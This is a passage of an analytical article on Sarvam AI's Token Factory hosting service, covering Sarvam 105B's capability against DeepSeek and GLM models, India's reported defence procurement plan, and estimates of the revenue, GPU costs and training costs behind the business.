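Sarvam 105B's tokeniser gives it a cost advantage that a quality test doesn't measure. At Token Factory's current prices, an output token from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs 2.2 times as much as one from Sarvam 105B. If DeepSeek's tokeniser split a Tamil answer into twice as many tokens as Sarvam's, the DeepSeek answer would cost 4.4 times as much and take longer to generate at the same speed. For the hospital in Maharashtra, a fluent, cheap Marathi answer may matter more than skill at the command line. The tendency to guess also matters, so the hospital should make the model answer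 from approved medical text, not from memory.

Sarvam also tested the model on a January 2026 paper of the JEE Main, an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. It got 70 of 75 questions right on the first attempt. Sarvam 105B can't process images, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro first described the diagrams in words.

### The plan for defence and aerospace

The government's reported plan for critical sectors would turn the preference for Indian models into policy. According to Business Standard, an official said the plan could include asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign companies' frontier models and agents completely. The government has also asked defence bodies, which are already building language models for disconnected systems, to review how they could use models from the IndiaAI Mission. The officials were unnamed and the plan was not final.

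One official said, without naming the models or the test, that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models. For Sarvam 105B, the figure depends heavily on the choice of test. In the company's own comparison with o4-mini, which was released in April 2025, the model's score was 89% of o4-mini's on one coding benchmark and 66% of o4-mini's on another. Its overall score from Artificial Analysis was about a third of V4 Pro's. Such percentages are a crude guide to capability, since the last few points on a benchmark often come from the hardest and most valuable tasks.

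How much the armed forces would lose by using a weaker model depends on the job. An army unit that wants to translate intercepted Punjabi messages and summarise them in English might lose nothing by choosing an Indian model. Sarvam 105B might do this work as well as any foreign model, or better. It can also run on far fewer GPUs than V4 Pro, and Sarvam's 30B model can run on a laptop, which would be useful at a remote post.

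A team that protects military networks would lose much more. It needs a model that can read unfamiliar code, find the flaw and test a repair, which is close to the command-line work on which Sarvam 105B scored 1.5%. Attackers aren't bound by India's procurement policy and could use the best model available. If the Indian team misses a flaw that V4 Pro would have found, using a model made in Bengaluru doesn't make the network safer.

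Confident errors are dangerous in planning. An officer who asks how much weight a bridge can carry needs either the right figure or a response saying the model can't provide it. Connecting the model to official engineering records would help, as would requiring a person to check the answer, but checking takes time the tool was supposed to save.

Supporters of the plan can fairly reply that these drawbacks will shrink. Military users would show Indian developers where their models fail, and Sarvam's trillion-parameter model may be much better than its current one. Supporters can also point out that a hidden fault in foreign weights could be disastrous in a war. But a ban would bring the drawbacks immediately, and Sarvam 105B hasn't had the published security testing that GLM and DeepSeek have.

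The policy could set a standard for each task instead of requiring every model to be Indian. The armed forces would have to use an Indian model if one met the standard. Otherwise, they could run tested foreign weights on disconnected machines, with a date for reviewing the exception and an Indian model ready as a fallback. It's unclear from Business Standard's report whether the government would allow this, because officials spoke of frontier models "developed by non-Indian companies" and didn't say how they would treat open weights that India runs itself. Before deciding, the defence ministry could run a blind comparison of Sarvam 105B and an offline copy of V4 Pro on a few hundred of its own tasks.

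## Work out whether selling foreign models helps pay for Indian ones

To catch up with the models it hosts, Sarvam would need a much larger training run than the one that produced Sarvam 105B, and it would earn nothing from that run until it had a model to sell. Kumar says token sales can help pay for the training, and Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, has defended the service on similar grounds.

Kumar puts India's demand at a few trillion tokens a day, most of them imported, which suggests a large market. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that Raghavan calls the aim of serving more of this demand from India "token sovereignty". According to Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), Token Factory is meant to offer cheap, fast inference to Indian businesses that need to keep their data in the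 country.

Critics worry that hosting foreign models, which is easier, will crowd out building Indian ones. A company that can earn money today by hosting DeepSeek may put fewer engineers and GPUs into a model of its own that could fail. Its customers would get used to foreign models, and after a few years it would be a reseller. Both sides could be partly right, because token sales might pay for some training while shrinking the market for the resulting model.

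### What 450 billion tokens a day might earn

Sarvam has published one useful number. In a blog post at the launch, it said it was already serving over 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Business Standard reported. The yearly revenue from that traffic is:

(tokens a day ÷ 1,000,000) × average price per million tokens × 365

Sarvam charges ₹14 per million tokens of fresh input, ₹0.25 for reused input and ₹55 for output. The average price is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the mix of the three, which Sarvam hasn't published. If 70% of the tokens were reused input, 25% fresh input and 5% output, the average would be ₹6.43 per million. At that price, Sarvam would take in about ₹29 lakh a day, or ₹106 crore a year.

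| Assumed traffic | Reused input | Fresh input | Output | Average price per million | Revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agents | 90% | 9% | 1% | ₹2.04 | ₹33 crore |
| Mixed | 70% | 25% | 5% | ₹6.43 | ₹106 crore |
| Little reuse | 20% | 65% | 15% | ₹17.40 | ₹286 crore |

The first two rows are probably closer to the truth. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reports that in July Sarvam handled 10 million API calls a day across all its products. If V4.1 Flash alone now gets that many, the average call contains 45,000 tokens. Calls that long usually come from agents or software that processes long documents.

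All three estimates assume that every token earns the list price. Sarvam published its traffic figure as the service opened, so trial customers and Sarvam's own products probably accounted for much of the traffic. Some may have earned nothing. Large customers may also have negotiated discounts.

Even so, these are large sums for Sarvam. Dhruvaraj puts the company's revenue at ₹45.1 crore in the financial year ending March 2026, up from ₹1.5 crore the year before. In the mixed case, one Chinese model would bring in more than twice what the whole company did that year.

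The other hosted models could add a lot of revenue, because some cost far more per token. With the same mix, GLM-5.3 would average ₹65 per million tokens, ten times as much as V4.1 Flash, so it would bring in the same revenue with a tenth of the traffic. Sarvam hasn't published volumes for GLM-5.3 or any of the other models.

### What is left after paying for GPUs

Sarvam hasn't published its costs either, but DeepSeek has published enough about its own service for a rough estimate. On one day in February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. It reused stored results for 56% of the input. These figures imply that one GPU could process about 4,000 of the remaining input tokens or generate about 1,850 output tokens a second.

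The estimate below rests on five assumptions:

- Each of Sarvam's GPUs does four times as much work as DeepSeek's did. Sarvam's are probably newer Blackwell chips, and V4.1 Flash probably uses about a third as many weights per token as the models DeepSeek was running. The gain would be larger still if Sarvam didn't generate text about four times as fast for each user, which leaves fewer users sharing a chip.
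- Sarvam keeps twice as many GPUs as the average load requires, to cope with busy hours.
- A GPU costs ₹250 an hour, including power and space. That is 80% more than the government's tender price for an H100.
- Reused input costs nothing to process.
- Staff, sales and storage are left out.

| Assumed traffic | GPUs | GPU cost a year | Revenue a year | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agents | 73 | ₹16 crore | ₹33 crore | ₹17 crore |
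| Mixed | 233 | ₹51 crore | ₹106 crore | ₹55 crore |
| Little reuse | 634 | ₹139 crore | ₹286 crore | ₹147 crore |

Sarvam would keep about half its revenue in each case. But if each of its GPUs did only twice as much work as one of DeepSeek's, its costs would double and almost all of that surplus would disappear.

Idle chips could also wipe it out. Sarvam had access to about 2,000 Blackwell chips in August and wanted 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj. At ₹250 an hour, 2,000 chips cost ₹438 crore a year whether or not anyone uses them, roughly four times the revenue in the mixed case. Some of them presumably run Sarvam's speech products or train its models, so Token Factory's revenue doesn't have to cover the cost of them all.

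Better software could make hosting more profitable. NVIDIA says its software has cut the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 on Blackwell chips up to fivefold. But Sarvam's rivals can use the same software, and competition would push prices down. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists the same version of V4.1 Flash at $0.15 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.01 for reused input and $0.60 for output. At the 2025 exchange rate of ₹88 to the dollar, the mixed traffic would cost ₹6.56 per million tokens at Doubleword, compared with ₹6.43 at Sarvam.

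Anyone can download the weights, so Sarvam can't charge much extra for the model itself. It could charge more for keeping data in India. A bank that must store payment data there might pay for that, but a student building an app probably wouldn't.

### What the trillion-parameter model might cost

Kumar announced the larger model in July and said Sarvam was training it from scratch in India to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kanchwala reported that Kumar expected it within six months, which means by the end of January 2027. On 25 November, Krishnan described it as still in progress. Sarvam hasn't said how much the model will cost.

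The size of the training run depends on how many weights the model uses for each token and how much text it trains on. Suppose the model uses 40 billion of its trillion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Scaling up from DeepSeek's V3 gives about 3.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost ₹55 crore at the tender price of ₹139 per GPU-hour. At half DeepSeek's efficiency, it would cost ₹110 crore.

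The final run is only part of the cost. Sarvam's first allocation cost about ₹246 crore, and most of it seems to have gone on experiments and other work. If the new model needs as much for experiments as the first, plus ₹110 crore for the final run, the total is about ₹350 crore. If the total cost grew in proportion to the final runs, it would be nearer ₹1,200 crore. Neither figure includes salaries.

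A year's surplus from V4.1 Flash would cover 5% of the estimated ₹350 crore cost if most traffic came from agents, 16% in the mixed case and 42% with little reuse. If the government again paid 40% of the GPU bill, the mixed-case surplus would cover about a quarter of Sarvam's share. To cover the full ₹350 crore in one year in the mixed case, Sarvam would need to serve 2.9 trillion tokens a day on V4.1 Flash, close to Kumar's estimate for the whole of India.

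At Sarvam's prices, the Indian market isn't very large yet. Three trillion tokens a day would be worth about ₹700 crore a year with the mixed traffic. Indian consumers spend at about that rate on the ChatGPT and Claude apps, judging by Dhruvaraj's figures for April to June. Token Factory sells to developers and businesses, so it gets none of that app spending directly.

For now, investors are the more important source of funds. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam raised $234 million in the first part of its latest round and that Nvidia then added $75 million. The total, about ₹2,700 crore, is almost eight times the ₹350 crore estimate, so Sarvam could probably finish this model without selling any DeepSeek tokens.

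The case for token sales is stronger for later models. A developer must keep training new models to stay competitive, and investors won't fund them indefinitely without seeing revenue. A hosting business that earns ₹55 crore a year and grows quickly would make the next funding round easier to raise, even if it covered only a small part of the training costs.

### What engineers learn from running models

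Hosting could also help Sarvam build models by giving its engineers practice. NVIDIA gives the most detailed account of this, describing how its engineers and Sarvam's made the Sarvam 30B model run four times as fast.

The engineers worked on traffic typical of voice assistants, with prompts of about 3,600 tokens and replies of 128. For 95% of requests, the reply had to start within a second and each further token had to follow within 15 milliseconds. When they timed each step on H100s, they found that the GPUs were losing time on small jobs between the large calculations. The router, which picks the experts for each token, was the worst case because it ran as several separate operations, each with a startup delay and extra trips to memory. The engineers merged these operations and cut the step from 560 microseconds to 134.

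Similar changes made each layer of the model about a third faster at reading prompts. The engineers then let GPUs mix prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (writing the response), which raised total output by 15%, but giving each stage its own GPU worked better for this model. Together, the software changes doubled the speed on H100s.

The second doubling came from moving to Blackwell chips and storing the weights with fewer digits. Nvidia sells those chips and has invested in Sarvam, so it has good reason to present the project as a success. Nvidia's account doesn't separate its engineers' work from that of Sarvam's engineers, so it is hard to know how much of the skill stayed in Bengaluru.

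Some of this experience carries over to training. During reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to generate many attempts, so an engine that runs twice as fast makes that stage much cheaper. Finding out why a GPU is idle is just as useful during training, and a faster router also helps. But training also needs code for adjusting the weights, which a hosting service never runs.

Engineers who host models also learn which designs are expensive to run. In its technical post on the 30B and 105B models, Sarvam says it chose their attention methods partly to reduce memory use during inference. A team that has paid to serve long prompts will probably think harder about memory when it designs its next model.

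Sarvam can also learn from its customers, if their contracts allow it to use their data. If insurers kept sending DeepSeek's model scanned claim forms in Kannada and correcting its answers, Sarvam would know what to train its next model to do and that somebody would pay for it. DeepSeek's licence also lets Sarvam train on the model's answers, though Sarvam could generate those on its own GPUs without selling access to anyone.

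Other hosting skills don't carry over to training. Splitting prefill from decode is no use in the main training run, because the model processes whole passages of existing text at once. Hosting also doesn't give engineers the practice with training data and long runs that Sarvam's team got from building its own models. India would most need that experience if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights.

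Kumar told Business Today (2026) that Sarvam's main measure is how much of the knowledge needed to build a globally competitive language model it can develop in-house, and that "the goal has been to maximise that fraction". By that measure, making DeepSeek's model run faster counts, but much less than training a good successor to Sarvam 105B.

### Are foreign models displacing Sarvam's own?

Indian models get little use across India, so foreign models have little to displace. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted two Indian models among the 257 on sale worldwide in August, and reported that American and Chinese models handled almost all of India's AI work. Most customers who choose DeepSeek on Token Factory were therefore probably already using a foreign model.

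Existing customers that built their software on Sarvam 105B can now switch to DeepSeek by changing the model's name in their code. Sarvam hasn't said how many tokens a day its own model handles, so nobody outside the company can tell whether customers are switching.

With the mixed traffic, Sarvam 105B currently averages ₹3.93 per million tokens, about 40% less than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but that is an introductory price. A version of Sarvam's price list without the offer shows ₹15 for fresh input, ₹5 for reused input and ₹60 for output, which would raise the average to ₹10.25. The same list shows no increase for V4.1 Flash. If those prices apply in January, Sarvam 105B will be 60% more expensive than V4.1 Flash, at least for English text. In Indian languages, Sarvam 105B's more efficient tokeniser would offset some or all of the difference.

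The rate limits also favour the foreign models. On the Growth plan, which costs ₹49,999 a month, a customer can send 1,000 requests a minute to V4.1 Flash but only 300 to Sarvam 105B. Sarvam attributes the lower limit to the model's size and computing needs. This explanation is strange because the same page lists a limit of 1,000 requests a minute for GLM-5.3, which costs more than ten times as much per token. Sarvam may have set aside fewer GPUs for its own model.

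Sarvam has shown little sign so far of ending investment in its own models. Kanchwala's *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* reports that in November the company released a version of its 105B model with better reasoning, tool use and Indian-language skills. The version's name, 1711, suggests it dates from 17 November, the day of the Token Factory announcement. In July, Sarvam appointed Devendra Singh Chaplot, who had worked at Mistral, to advise on its most advanced models.

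Sarvam has also been hiring for its commercial side. In November it appointed Sashikumar Sreedharan, the former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) presents this as a sign of changing priorities. It might be, but a company with ₹45 crore in revenue and a valuation of about $1.5 billion needs someone to find customers, whichever models it sells.

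The two businesses are most likely to compete for GPUs. If a Blackwell chip trains twice as fast as an H100 and Sarvam trains half as efficiently as DeepSeek, the final run for the trillion-parameter model would occupy all 2,000 of Sarvam's chips for about 80 days. In the mixed case, each chip that serves V4.1 Flash brings in about ₹45 lakh a year, while a chip used for training brings in nothing until the model is ready. Subsidised GPUs for the new model would ease this conflict, because Sarvam wouldn't have to choose between serving customers and training the model.

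### What happened to other companies that do both

A company can host other developers' models and still train its own. Amazon sells access to models from Anthropic, Meta and others while developing its Nova models, and Alibaba's cloud offers DeepSeek's models alongside its own Qwen models. But both companies have large profits from other businesses to pay for research, so they are poor guides to what a startup can afford.

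01.AI, a Chinese startup that the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, is closer to Sarvam in size and a more worrying example. It trained the well-regarded Yi models and reached a valuation of $1 billion within months. In early 2025 it gave up training the largest models and began selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

Critics of Token Factory could fairly cite 01.AI as an example of what they fear. But 01.AI moved away from training because it concluded that the largest training runs cost too much when others were giving away strong models, not because it had a profitable hosting business. Sarvam would face the same pressure even if it had never hosted a foreign model, and it would have less revenue to help it keep training.

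Krutrim put DeepSeek's models on its cloud in 2025. Junior VC's *Can $1.5B Sarvam be India’s Intelligence Infrastructure?* reports that by late that year the company had gone through three rounds of layoffs affecting its linguistics team, which collected and cleaned training data for Indian languages. Nothing shows that hosting DeepSeek's models led to the cuts.

India would have few replacements if Sarvam went the same way. Sarvam raised $345 million of the $399 million that went to Indian startups building AI for the country's languages (Das, 2026, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*). BharatGen would still be training models with public money, but no other private Indian company in this field has nearly as much money as Sarvam.

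### Figures Sarvam could publish

Sarvam could settle much of this argument by publishing the figures, without revealing customers' names or trade secrets. They would be most useful if published every quarter, starting with the quarter before the launch.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Paid tokens per day for each model, split into fresh input, reused input and output | Actual revenue, and Sarvam 105B's share of use |
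| Token Factory's revenue minus the full cost of its GPUs, including idle ones | Whether hosting makes any money to spend on training |
| GPU-hours spent on training and on serving foreign models | Whether hosting is taking chips away from training |
| Number of engineers who work mainly on training | Whether it is taking people away |
| Use of Sarvam 105B by customers who also try a foreign model | Whether they keep using the Indian model |
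| Total spending on the trillion-parameter model, and who paid | How much of the bill token sales covered |

The shares can be misleading without the totals. Sarvam has lost nothing if Sarvam 105B's share of tokens falls because DeepSeek brings in new customers, but the critics have a point if existing customers are sending fewer requests to Sarvam 105B each month. Similarly, training could fall from half of Sarvam's GPU use to a quarter and still be growing if total use had more than doubled.

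The government could ask for some of these figures as a condition of further support for the trillion-parameter model. It could also require Sarvam to devote a minimum number of engineers and GPU-hours to training, and check this once a year, without restricting what the company hosts.

The timing of the model's release will also provide evidence. Large training runs often take longer than planned, so a delay of a month or two beyond January would mean little. It would be more worrying if the date kept slipping while Sarvam bought thousands more GPUs and used most of them to serve other companies' models.
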